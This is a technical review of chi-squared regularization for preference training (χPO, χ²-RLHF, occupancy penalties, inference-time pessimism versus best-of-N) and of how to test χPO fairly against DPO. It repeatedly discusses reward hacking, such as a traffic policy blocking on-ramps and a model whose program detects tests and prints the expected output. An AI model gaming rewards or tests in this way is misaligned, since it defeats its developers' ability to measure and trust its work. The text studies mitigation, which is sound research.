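The custom code should first reproduce a DPO baseline. With the exponential term dropped, γ = 1 and the outer clip off, its loss should match that of the library's own DPO on every batch. Before the first update, every log ratio should be zero and the loss should be log 2, or 0.693. If they aren't, the model and the reference are processing the text differently, perhaps because of dropout, numerical precision or truncation. A small mismatch may go unnoticed in DPO, but χPO exponentiates it. It's also worth setting the number of passes through the data explicitly, because TRL's default is three and overoptimization often worsens with longer training.

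The next step is to log the distribution of log ratios in the baseline run, separately for chosen and rejected responses. Hugging Face's trainer records the averages of β log z. Dividing these by β gives the average log ratios, but averages hide the extremes. If 19 responses have a log ratio of 0 and one has a log ratio of 20, the average log ratio is 1 but the average z is about 24 million. The 95th and 99th percentiles and the maximum are more useful.

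Held-out responses also help check whether the data came from π_ref. If it did, the ratio z averages to 1 over these responses for any trained model. Apart from sampling error, at most one response in 21 can then have a ratio above 21, and the average log ratio can't be above zero. Clear violations mean that some other model or person wrote the responses, so the theorem's assumption about the data is false. The test doesn't work on training pairs because the model has been fitted to them.

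A good first χPO run uses α = 1/4 and γ = 1, for which the gradients vary least. If that run is stable, α = 1 is worth trying next, which gives the chi-squared penalty itself and a much lower ceiling on the ratios. Huang and colleagues recommend a small search but don't specify an order. Starting with the smaller α is a precaution based on the gradient factor.

The next step is to sweep β separately for each combination of α and γ. Dividing the best β for DPO by α + γ gives a starting point with the same initial gradient as DPO. If DPO works best at 0.05, the starting point is 0.14 for α = 1/4 and γ = 0.1, but 0.025 for α = γ = 1. The gradients match only near the start of training, so the sweep should include values several times smaller and larger. DPO should get as many trials as χPO. The final choice should depend on judgments of the models' answers, since the implicit reward's accuracy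 is a poor guide to their quality.

It helps to record how often each clip is active and how large the gradient is throughout these runs. TRL logs the gradient's norm before scaling the gradient down to a maximum norm of 1.0. If one pair produces an enormous gradient, this scaling shrinks the contribution of every other pair in the batch almost to nothing. TRL also filters NaN and infinite values out of the logged loss by default, so it's best to turn off `logging_nan_inf_filter` while testing. If a developer changes only the loss, the logged rewards may still use DPO's formula. The logged accuracy is still correct, because both links rise with z and so rank the two responses in the same order.

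Huang and colleagues report the instability, the underflow and the benefit of clipping. The interpretations below are inferences from the formulas.

| Symptom | What it suggests | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The loss becomes infinite or NaN | An exponential has overflowed | Apply the inner clip before the exponential and use 32-bit arithmetic |
| The exponential often underflows | Responses have lost nearly all their probability, which a small γ permits | Raise γ or β, and compute the log term directly |
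| The gradient norm jumps on a few batches | A rejected response has a very large ratio | Lower α or the learning rate |
| The inner clip is often active at α = 1 | Ratios are far above the theoretical ceiling | Check the data and the summation, then lower the learning rate |
| Many pairs pass the outer clip with the chosen response ahead | The model is memorizing labels, or R_max is too small | Train for fewer passes or raise R_max |
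| Many pairs pass the outer clip with the rejected response ahead | These pairs no longer correct the model | Restart with a lower learning rate, a smaller α or a larger R_max |
| Gradients stall while both log ratios are strongly negative | The chi-squared term has vanished and only βγ remains | Raise γ, and check whether chosen responses are losing probability |

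## Training or sampling against an explicit reward model

χPO stores rewards in the policy's density ratios, which is why it needs the KL term, a limit on implicit rewards and careful handling of exponentials. A developer who already has a reward model r̂ can apply the chi-squared penalty to it directly, either by training the policy with reinforcement learning or by sampling from the reference policy and choosing among the results. Neither route has to recover rewards from probabilities, so the penalty can be pure chi-squared and a response can safely fall to zero probability.

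### χ²-RLHF

Huang and colleagues analyse the training route in an appendix and call it χ²-RLHF. It fits r̂ to the preference pairs by maximum likelihood, as ordinary RLHF does. It then takes a second dataset of n_x prompts, with no responses or labels, and looks for the policy that maximizes the average over those prompts of

E_π[ r̂(x, y) ] − (β/2) · E_π[ z / (1 + ηz) ]

With η = 0, the second term is the pure chi-squared penalty, apart from a constant. (Huang and colleagues write β where this formula has β/2.) A positive η smooths the penalty. The expression z/(1 + ηz) stays close to z when z is much smaller than 1/η and never exceeds 1/η.

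The smoothing is there because developers estimate the average penalty from a finite sample of prompts. Suppose a policy copies π_ref on every prompt except one in 10,000, where its coverage coefficient is 100 million. Its average coefficient is about 10,000, but a sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing the exception and giving an estimate of 1. The unsmoothed estimate is unreliable for such a policy, even though those rare prompts can reduce its average reward by at most R_max/10,000. Capping the penalty keeps it in proportion to this possible loss.

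In halved units, the theorem allows η up to β/(16R_max). At that value the penalty on a response can reach 8R_max, so the penalty for an extreme departure from π_ref still far exceeds any possible reward. For β = 0.1 and R_max = 1, η is 0.00625. A ratio of 10 then counts as 9.4, and a ratio of a million counts as 160.

There is a trap in the implementation. Under KL, the score that PPO and other policy-gradient methods use for each sampled response is r̂ − β log z, which is also the expression inside the objective. Under chi-squared the two differ, because raising π(y) raises both the chance of sampling y and the penalty on it. Differentiating π²/π_ref gives 2z, so the correct score is r̂ − βz, although the objective contains only (β/2)z. A developer who copies the penalty from the objective into the PPO reward trains with half the intended strength. With smoothing, and with u for the summed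 log ratio, the score is

```
s     = 1 / (exp(-u) + eta)        # equals z / (1 + eta * z)
score = r_hat - (beta / 2) * s * (2 - eta * s)
```

The code should treat the score as a constant when computing gradients. This form also avoids χPO's overflow problem, because s approaches 1/η when u is very large and zero when u is very negative.

Theorem B.1 gives the guarantee. Write L_R for log(|R|/δ), where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and L_Π for log(|Π|/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, for every comparator π* at once,

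J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ R_max e^(2R_max) √( C(π*) L_R / n ) + β C(π*) + R_max² e^(4R_max) L_R / (βn) + R_max √( L_Π / n_x ) + ε_opt

The first three terms match those for χPO, with R_max in place of V_max. This could be a large reduction, since an ordinary network's V_max can be far larger than R_max. Developers routinely clip a reward model's output to a known range, which they can do without affecting the policy class.

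The last two terms are the extra error from this approach. R_max √(L_Π/n_x) is the error from using a sample of prompts, and reducing it requires only more unlabeled prompts. With R_max = 1 and L_Π = 20, 200,000 prompts bring it to 0.01. ε_opt is the amount by which reinforcement learning misses the best value of the objective. The bound includes this error explicitly, whereas χPO's theorem assumes exact minimization, but nobody can measure it for a language model without knowing the best value.

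The theorem still requires the true reward to be among the candidate rewards and the smoothed optimum to be in the policy class. As printed, it also permits η = 0, which conflicts with Huang and colleagues' later statement that without smoothing the guarantee must depend on the largest density ratio. A developer relying on the theorem should keep η positive. The experiments in the χPO paper test only χPO, so the support for χ²-RLHF is theoretical.

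### Bounding true reward by correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) ran reinforcement learning with a chi-squared penalty in *Correlated Proxies*. Their argument for the penalty applies to any proxy reward, including a hand-written one. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. A policy optimized for average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

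They call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on behaviour from the reference policy (which they call the base policy). They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy does. This excludes cases where the reward never correlated with the true reward, and cases where the policy improves by less than hoped.

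A lower bound on true improvement follows in a few lines. Let A and B be the proxy and the true reward, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and let ρ be their correlation. Then

B = ρA + √(1 − ρ²) · E

where E also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with A. A policy whose proxy gain is G = E_π[A] has a true gain of ρG + √(1 − ρ²) · E_π[E]. The developer can measure G but not E_π[E]. By Cauchy-Schwarz, however, E_π[E] can't be below −√(2χ²), where 2χ² is the chi-squared divergence without its factor of one half. So

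true gain ≥ ρG − √(1 − ρ²) · √(2χ²)

Laidlaw and colleagues publish a slightly different version, which comes from splitting A into a part along B and a remainder:

true gain ≥ ( G − √(1 − ρ²) · √(2χ²) ) / ρ

Both are valid, and the published one is higher whenever either is above zero. It guarantees an improvement when the proxy gain exceeds √(1 − ρ²) times √(2χ²).

For example, suppose the proxy follows a normal distribution under the reference policy and correlates with the true reward at ρ = 0.8. One way to optimize the proxy is to keep only the responses that score highest on it. The gains below are in standard deviations.

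| Responses kept | Coverage coefficient | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 2 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Top tenth | 10 | 1.76 | −0.06 |
| Top hundredth | 100 | 2.67 | −4.1 |

If the true reward were jointly normal with the proxy, the true gains would be 0.64, 1.40 and 2.13, and stricter selection would keep increasing the true reward. The bound also covers much worse cases, because a correlation of 0.8 over all responses still allows the proxy's errors to be concentrated in the highest-scoring hundredth.

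The bound suggests maximizing E_π[r̂] − λ√(2χ²), with λ = σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. Unlike χPO's theorem, it gives a penalty strength that depends on quantities a developer can estimate. They could estimate ρ by carefully rating a sample of the reference policy's responses and correlating the ratings with the proxy's scores. Random noise in the ratings would lower the measured correlation and make the penalty stronger than necessary, which is safer than making it too weak.

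At any given policy, the gradient of the square-root penalty equals that of an ordinary chi-squared penalty with β = λ/√(2χ²). This equivalent β falls as χ² grows, so the penalty on each further training step grows more slowly than under a fixed β. With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the equivalent β is 0.6 when 2χ² is 1 and 0.2 when 2χ² is 9.

Maximizing this objective doesn't guarantee that the true reward will rise, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such a guarantee is difficult to obtain in general. But a developer can evaluate the bound for the trained policy. If the value is clearly positive and the estimates of ρ and the divergence are accurate, the policy is better than the reference.

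### Penalizing states as well as actions

When a chatbot answers a single prompt, its policy doesn't affect which prompts arrive. In tasks with many steps, an action also affects which situations come up later, so a penalty that compares only the two policies' choices in each situation can miss most of the difference between them.

Suppose an agent can enter a bad state that it can't leave. The reference policy enters it with probability 0.1% per step and the trained policy with probability 1%. The KL divergence between their choices at any one step is only 0.014. But after 100 steps, the reference policy has a 10% chance of being in the bad state and the trained policy has a 63% chance.

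Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalize the divergence between occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of states and actions it encounters over a whole run, with later steps discounted. The difference matters in one of their test environments, where a policy manages a diabetic patient's insulin and the proxy reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. The policy can stay close to the reference policy at every decision, giving only slightly less insulin each time, and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They also prove that almost no penalty based only on action distributions can support a lower bound like theirs.

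Nobody can calculate an occupancy measure directly in a complex environment, so they train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the trained policy's state-action pairs from those of the reference policy. At its optimum, the discriminator's output d(s, a) is the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancies. The algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, alternates between updating this network and running PPO on the adjusted reward

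r̂(s, a) − ( λ / √(2χ²) ) · exp( d(s, a) )

where it estimates 2χ² as the average of exp(d) − 1 over the trained policy's behaviour. The coefficient already includes the doubling that chi-squared requires in a policy gradient. A poor discriminator would give a poor penalty, particularly in rare states, where it has few examples from the reference policy to learn from.

A language model that answers single prompts doesn't require a discriminator, because the density ratio of a response can be computed from the two models' probabilities. The two kinds of penalty also coincide in this setting. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ as developers train language models on multi-turn conversations or tool use, where the model's own actions determine what it reads next.

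### Chi-squared against KL in five environments

They tested the penalties in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, and in language-model training. For the language model, a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The table gives each method's median true reward over five random seeds at its best penalty strength. The occupancy columns show the better of two versions, one covering states alone and the other covering state-action pairs. Traffic and insulin rewards are in thousands.

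| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Action KL | Action χ² | Occupancy KL | Occupancy χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.6 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.07 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

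Training without a penalty was much worse than not training at all in every environment. Penalizing occupancies produced most of the further improvement. In the insulin environment, neither action penalty matched the reference policy, while both occupancy penalties cut the reference policy's losses by about a third. Outside language models, replacing KL with chi-squared in an action penalty made little difference, and KL did slightly better in three of the four environments.

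With occupancy penalties, chi-squared did much better than KL in the grid world and slightly better in traffic and insulin dosing. In the pandemic simulation, KL had the higher median, but its results varied by more than the difference between the two medians. The version of the occupancy penalty also matters. In traffic, the chi-squared penalty on states alone reached only −2.18, barely above the reference policy.

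For the language model, chi-squared regularization improved on the reference policy by 0.57, and KL regularization improved on it by 0.44. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than KL's standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds, so five seeds are too few to establish that chi-squared gives better answers. Chi-squared's results varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The true reward was itself a learned model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that training could exploit it too with enough optimization.

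Selecting each penalty's strength by true reward makes all the methods look better than they would in practice, because a developer can't observe the true reward so freely. Laidlaw and colleagues also report that the chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths. That may matter more than a small difference between the best results to a developer who has to choose the strength with little feedback.

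### Why best-of-N gets worse with more samples

A developer can also leave the model alone and use the reward model when answering. The common way to do this is best-of-N sampling: draw N responses from π_ref and return the one with the highest fitted reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this method and propose a replacement that uses chi-squared regularization. (Audrey Huang is the first author of both this paper and the χPO paper.)

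They take the reward model as given. For one prompt, let ε be its root-mean-square error over responses from π_ref. They show that best-of-N falls short of a comparator π* by at most about

R_max · C(π*) · log(R_max/ε) / N + ε√N

once N is large enough compared with C(π*). The first part falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as the comparator's. The second part rises because the sample is also more likely to contain one that the reward model overrates. The √N comes from the coverage argument behind χPO. Best-of-N can return a response only if it appears among the N draws, so no density ratio exceeds N, the coverage coefficient is at most N and the average reward error is at most ε√N.

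If R_max = 1, C(π*) = 10 and ε = 0.01, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound is lowest near N = 160, at about 0.19, and rises to 0.91 by N = 8,192. Huang, Block and colleagues construct problems on which the error itself rises when N is too large. They also show that even the ideal N can leave an error of order ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves an error of order ε. For ε = 0.001, these errors are 0.01 and 0.001, respectively.

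In best-of-N sampling, N controls both how widely the method searches and how cautious it is, so a developer can't increase one without reducing the other. Best-of-N comes close to the best possible rate when the comparator's largest density ratio, not just its average, is small. Even then, a developer would have to find the right N, which can differ from prompt to prompt.

### Sampling with chi-squared weights

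Their replacement, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the optimal policy for the pure chi-squared penalty. Each response's weight is the density ratio given earlier for that policy, with the constant 1 absorbed into λ:

z(y) = max( 0, ( r̂(y) − λ ) / β )

Here λ is the score below which a response gets no probability, not the penalty strength in the correlation bound.

The algorithm first draws N responses, scores them and finds the λ for which their weights average 1. Finding λ takes little more computation than sorting the scores. The algorithm then goes through responses from π_ref one at a time and accepts each with probability z(y)/M, where M = (R_max − λ)/β is the highest possible weight. It returns the first response it accepts, or an ordinary sample from π_ref if it accepts none of the N.

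Suppose that 999 of 1,000 responses score 0.5, one scores 1, and β is 0.1. Then λ is 0.4005, and the weights are 0.995 for each ordinary response and about 6 for the outlier. The algorithm returns the outlier 0.6% of the time. Sampling in proportion to exp(r̂/β), as a KL penalty prescribes, would return it 13% of the time, and best-of-1,000 would always return it. If the outlier's true reward is 0 and the other scores are right, the three methods' average true rewards are 0.497, 0.435 and 0, respectively. If all the scores are right, the averages are 0.503, 0.565 and 1, so the algorithm does worse than the other two methods in that case.

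When β is large enough to keep every ratio above zero, the optimal ratio is 1 + (r̂ − m)/β, where m is the average score under π_ref. Weighting the true reward r by this ratio shows that the policy's gain over π_ref equals the covariance of r̂ and r under π_ref, divided by β. So if the reward model correlates positively with the true reward on a prompt, a chi-squared policy in this range can't be worse than the reference policy, or in Laidlaw and colleagues' terms, can't hack the reward. This range is conservative, since scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.5 can require β of at least 0.5, which limits every ratio to 2.

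The general guarantee covers smaller β as well. For N at least of order R_max/β, up to a logarithm, the shortfall against any comparator is at most of order

ε√C(π*) + β C(π*) + ε²/β

These are the estimation, bias and overoptimization terms from χPO's theorem. Setting β to ε/√C(π*) makes their sum proportional to ε√C(π*), which matches a lower bound for all methods up to a constant factor. In the numerical example for best-of-N, with β near 0.003 and N of at least a few hundred, the sum is about 0.09, half of best-of-N's lowest value.

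With β fixed, drawing more responses can't push the result below this guarantee, though a result that started out better than the guarantee can still get somewhat worse. The developer can therefore choose N based on the computing budget and tune only β, although the ideal β again depends on quantities they don't know.

Rejection sampling is practical here because chi-squared regularization keeps the weights small. The average weight is 1, so the algorithm needs about M draws to accept one, where M is the upper bound on the weights and is usually close to R_max/β. With a KL penalty, the number of draws can be of order exp(R_max/β), or about 22,000 when β = 0.1 and R_max = 1. The algorithm needs only scores, not density ratios, so it works with a model whose probabilities the developer can't see. However, it has to repeat the sampling for every prompt, while a trained policy answers with a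 single sample.

### Accuracy on mathematics and science questions

Huang, Block and colleagues compared the two sampling methods on school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), the mathematics and chemistry parts of a general knowledge test (MMLU), and harder mathematics problems (MATH). They generated 20,000 responses to each prompt and resampled from them. The table shows results for Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, with four reward models. Each cell gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over ordinary sampling, first for the chi-squared method, then for best-of-8,192.

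| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The chi-squared method has the higher figure in eight of the twelve comparisons. The reported error ranges overlap in all but one, GSM8K with the weakest reward model. In that case, as N grew, best-of-N first improved on ordinary sampling and then fell below it, while the chi-squared method's accuracy kept rising.

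The table also favors the chi-squared method, because it uses the best β for each entry but a fixed and very large N for best-of-N. A developer who tuned N would probably see a smaller difference. The results do support the narrower claim that the chi-squared method protects against setting N too high when the reward model is weak.

Huang, Block and colleagues suspect that some of the benefit doesn't show up on these tasks. Each answer is either right or wrong, and the ideal policy samples the right ones in proportion to their reference probabilities. All its responses then have the same density ratio, so its largest ratio equals its average. In theory, best-of-N is nearly optimal in this case. The researchers expect a bigger gap on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging a whole proof, but leave testing this to future work.

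### Online training and verifiable rewards

Chi-squared penalties have been used longer in reinforcement learning outside language modeling. Huang and colleagues cite five works from 2020 to 2024 that use them for embodied tasks such as robot control. In the language model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, training is online in that the policy generates new responses throughout, but the proxy reward stays fixed.

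Much current training takes its reward from a program, such as an answer checker or software tests. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that such training commonly adds a KL penalty. Whether a chi-squared penalty would work better depends on how much the developer trusts the program, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose a response scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. For a single prompt, the optimal policy under either the KL or the chi-squared penalty gives all passing responses one density ratio and all failing responses another, so the relative probabilities of the passing responses don't change. Replacing KL with chi-squared has the same effect on that prompt as changing β, and gives no extra protection against a response that passes by exploiting the checker.

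The KL and chi-squared penalties have different effects when prompts vary in difficulty. The table compares KL at β = 0.1 with chi-squared at β = 0.01, which give nearly the same result on prompts where π_ref passes 1% of the time.

| Pass rate of the reference policy | Optimum under KL | Optimum under chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 69% | 1.0% |
| 0.0001% | 2.2% | 0.01% |

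On the hardest prompts, chi-squared keeps the policy much closer to its starting point. This is valuable if a response that passes once in a million samples is probably an exploit, for instance a program that detects the tests and prints the expected output. If it is the first correct solution to a hard problem, the same penalty prevents the model from learning it. (An actual run can reinforce only the responses it happens to sample, so it may not approach either optimum on such prompts.)

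Resetting the reference policy to the current policy after each stage of training would loosen the limit. Under chi-squared regularization, a pass rate of 0.01% could rise to 1% in the first stage and 100% in the second. An exploit that starts with a probability of one in a million could reach 100% in three stages.

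## Running and reading the empirical tests

The theorem's bound is too loose to settle whether χPO gives better answers than DPO, so experiments are needed. Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on a language model in the February 2025 version of their paper, and they call the evaluation preliminary. χPO tolerated long training and weak regularization much better than DPO did, but the results give little evidence that a well-tuned χPO model beats a well-tuned DPO model.

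### The summarization experiment

The task was to summarize Reddit posts, using TL;DR, a 2020 dataset of comparisons between summaries. The reference policy was Pythia-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model that had already been fine-tuned on example summaries. Huang and colleagues trained it on 92,900 comparisons in batches of 64, or about 1,450 updates per epoch (one pass through the data). Both methods used the same optimizer and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, with a cosine schedule that lowers the rate smoothly over the run.

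Each trained model summarized 512 held-out posts in at most 200 tokens each, always taking the most probable next token. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, then compared each summary with the one for the same post in the fine-tuning dataset, seeing the two in random order. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won, so 50% means its summaries did about as well as the dataset's. Each figure below is an average over the final checkpoints from three random seeds, with the standard error across seeds.

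| β | Epochs | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) | α, γ in χPO | DPO's β with the same initial gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 1/4, 1 | 0.0625 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 1, 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 1/4, 0.1 | 0.0175 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 1/4, 0.1 | 0.00175 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 1/4, 0.1 | 0.00175 |
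| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 1/4, 0.1 | 0.00175 |

The α column is based on the assumption that the published settings are values of 1 + α. If they are, only the two-epoch run at β = 0.05 used the full chi-squared penalty, and the runs in the other five rows used the milder divergence, for which the theory gives weaker guarantees.

Huang and colleagues also tracked the models every 250 updates over two epochs. DPO's win rate peaked after about half an epoch, with high variance between seeds, and then fell. χPO's rose smoothly and levelled off during the second epoch. At the same β, χPO's KL divergence from the reference policy stayed well below DPO's, though the KL measurements are averages over only two of the seeds.

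### The tie at the standard setting

Huang and colleagues regard β = 0.05 and one epoch as a standard setup for DPO. In that setup, χPO leads DPO by 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.5 points on the difference, and they acknowledge that the lead isn't significant. Both methods also get their best results in the table there, so the table contains no evidence that χPO's best result is better than DPO's.

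The tuning favoured χPO too. For a fixed β, Huang and colleagues tried two values of α and two of γ for χPO, while DPO has neither parameter and ran once at each setting. If the four configurations were equally good and they picked the best using the same scores they reported, the expected inflation in χPO's score would be about one standard error, or 1.3 points here. They don't say how they chose. Using separate prompts and seeds for the search would remove this inflation, but χPO would still have had more chances to find a good configuration.

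Both methods used the same learning rate, which Huang and colleagues describe as a way to keep the comparison fair. This simplifies the comparison but may not make it fair, because a rate that suits one loss may not suit the other.

The ± figures understate the uncertainty in each win rate because they measure only the variation between seeds. Sampling 512 posts adds an error of about 2.2 points to a single run. If every run used the same posts, averaging over seeds doesn't remove the part of that error that comes from the choice of posts. Some of it cancels in a comparison of the two methods if both summarize the same posts.

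### Longer training and weaker regularization

The other five differences are much larger. At β = 0.05, χPO leads by 5.8 points after two epochs and 10 points after four, both more than five times their standard errors. At β = 0.005, DPO's win rate falls as low as 0.5%, or two or three wins in 512 comparisons, while χPO's stays above 50%. The search for α and γ could not plausibly explain differences this large.

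A stronger penalty under the same nominal β might explain the two-epoch result. With α = γ = 1, χPO behaves at the start of training like DPO with β = 0.1, twice the value used in the DPO run. A DPO run at β = 0.1 would show how much of the 5.8 points comes from the stronger penalty alone.

That explanation fails for the last four rows. With α = 1/4 and γ = 0.1, χPO initially restrains the model only about a third as much as DPO does at the same β, yet it degrades far less. The two methods differ in how they respond to large changes. Suppose β = 0.005, the rejected response's ratio stays at 1, and the chosen response has to produce a margin of 1 by itself. Its log ratio must reach 200 under DPO but only about 21 under χPO with these settings. In a 50-token summary, each token must become 55 times as probable under DPO and about 1.5 times as probable under χPO. No token can become 55 times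 as probable unless the reference policy gave it a probability below 2%, so DPO almost never reaches the margin this way, and its loss keeps pushing the rejected responses down.

χPO also directs more of its gradient to the chosen response once the pair has begun to separate. With log ratios of 10 for the chosen response and −10 for the rejected one, these settings weight the chosen response's log-probability about 26 times as heavily, whereas DPO weights both equally. This could explain why χPO survives at β = 0.005, but it's an inference from the formulas. Huang and colleagues don't report the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses that would confirm it.

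χPO isn't immune to long training. At β = 0.05, its win rate falls from 56.1% after two epochs to 48.0% after four. If weak regularization caused that fall, a tenfold smaller β should make it worse, but with the same α and γ the four-epoch win rate at β = 0.005 is 51.6%. The difference of 3.6 points is about twice its standard error, which could be chance with three seeds. It may also mean that the fall has another cause. More epochs let a model move further from the reference policy, but they also show it the same labels again, and memorizing noisy labels is ordinary overfitting. The experiment doesn't separate the two.

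Huang and colleagues describe χPO as robust "over two orders of magnitude of β", but the two values in the table differ by only a factor of ten. Both are at or below the standard value for DPO, so the experiment doesn't show how either method performs when β is too large.

### Missing baselines and mismatched measurements

The table has no row for the reference policy, so readers can't tell whether a χPO win rate of 48% or 51% is better or worse than the model's starting point. Adding that row would have tested the theory's guarantee that χPO won't end up much worse than the reference policy.

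The experiment also violates the theorem's assumption that the reference policy wrote the summaries in the training data, since the comparisons date from 2020 and Pythia from 2023. The results are evidence about how χPO performs on a typical public dataset, not a test of the theorem.

Huang and colleagues took the most probable token at each step when computing win rates, but drew ordinary random samples when computing KL. The theorem concerns the average reward of ordinary samples. Choosing the most probable output can exaggerate a difference between methods or hide it, as the earlier example with four responses shows. At β = 0.1, the KL policy would always give the bad response and the mixed policy would always give the safe one, which widens the gap in true reward from 0.33 to 0.5. When each method uses its best β, both would always give the safe response, and the gap of 0.04 would vanish.

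The model's small size probably also favoured χPO. On the same task, Rafailov and colleagues found that their smallest model, also with one billion parameters, degraded fastest. A method that prevents overoptimization helps more where overoptimization is severe. An experiment with a one-billion-parameter model can't show whether χPO's advantage persists in models with tens or hundreds of billions.

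### What related experiments suggest

Since the team that proposed χPO also ran this test, results from other groups would be especially useful. Experiments on related methods give some reason for caution about the size of any improvement. *PORT* (2024) compared DPO with three alternatives on the GSM8K arithmetic problems after tuning each method extensively. DPO scored 58.9%, ahead of IPO (56.4%), ORPO (55.4%) and KTO (54.6%). ORPO combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning, and KTO learns from responses individually labelled good or bad. None of the three uses χPO's link function, so the result isn't direct evidence about χPO, but it shows that a reasonable argument for replacing DPO's loss doesn't guarantee better scores once DPO is well tuned.

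The starting model can also change which loss looks best. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested several DPO variants on base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Some methods did best on base models and others on instruction-tuned ones, and the ranking changed between benchmarks. For the instruction-tuned models, the survey used new responses written by the starting model instead of existing ones. χPO's theory calls for this kind of data, so a test of χPO should include it.

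A lower KL divergence doesn't by itself make a policy better. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fine-tunes the reward model itself to be pessimistic, then trains policies against it using PPO, with and without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, training against an ordinary reward model led to reward hacking, while training against the pessimistic one produced good policies at a large KL divergence from the reference policy. A KL penalty would have excluded those policies. χPO's lower KL curve in the summarization experiment therefore confirms that it regularizes more strongly, but the evidence that it regularizes better has to come from the win rates.

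χPO also has rivals that start from the same idea. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, propose two pessimistic training methods, P3O and PRPO, with proofs that their objectives are robust to overoptimization. Beating DPO would suggest that pessimism helps. To show that chi-squared divergence is a good way to supply it, an experiment would have to include at least one other pessimistic method.

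### Designing a fair comparison

A useful test begins with pairs of responses sampled from the reference policy. People can label the pairs, or a large "gold" reward model can stand in for them, as in Gao's experiments. The gold model makes it easy to measure true quality and lets the researcher generate labels that follow Bradley-Terry exactly. Both methods should use its scores only through the labels on the fixed training pairs. Because training may eventually exploit the gold model's errors, a different judge or a group of people should check a sample of the final answers. Huang and colleagues chose a sound judge in this respect, since GPT-4o played no part in labelling the 2020 comparisons.

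Each method should get the same number of training runs for tuning. For example, 24 runs would cover eight values of β at three learning rates for DPO, or four values of β and two of α at the same three rates for χPO, with γ fixed at 1. The ranges of β should extend well above and below each method's best value. If the best result lies at the edge of a range, that range should be extended.

Researchers should save checkpoints at least every eighth of an epoch, since DPO peaked after only half an epoch in the original experiment. They should choose among these checkpoints by win rate on a set of tuning prompts rather than by training loss. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that a policy with a lower DPO loss can have a lower win rate, even when the true preference probabilities are known. The χPO and DPO losses also can't be compared with each other, because they convert the same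 density ratios into different margins. Once the best configuration and stopping point are fixed, researchers should train again with new seeds and compute the final scores on a separate set of prompts.

Those new runs should stop at the chosen point but keep the original learning-rate schedule. A one-epoch run ends with a learning rate near zero, but halfway through a two-epoch run the cosine schedule has lowered the rate by only about half, so the two models can differ even though they were trained on the same data.

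The sample should be large enough to detect a difference that matters. Suppose χPO's true advantage is two points, and the two methods get different verdicts on 30% of prompts. Detecting that advantage four times out of five, at the 5% significance level, takes about 6,000 prompts for a single pair of models. Variation between training runs is just as much of a problem. If it stayed as large as in the original experiment, detecting two points would take about 36 runs per method. More prompts would reduce that number, because some of the variation comes from judging only 512 summaries. Comparing χPO's answers directly with DPO's also helps, since it removes the noise from judging both against a third set of answers. With only three seeds, a team should expect to detect only large differences.

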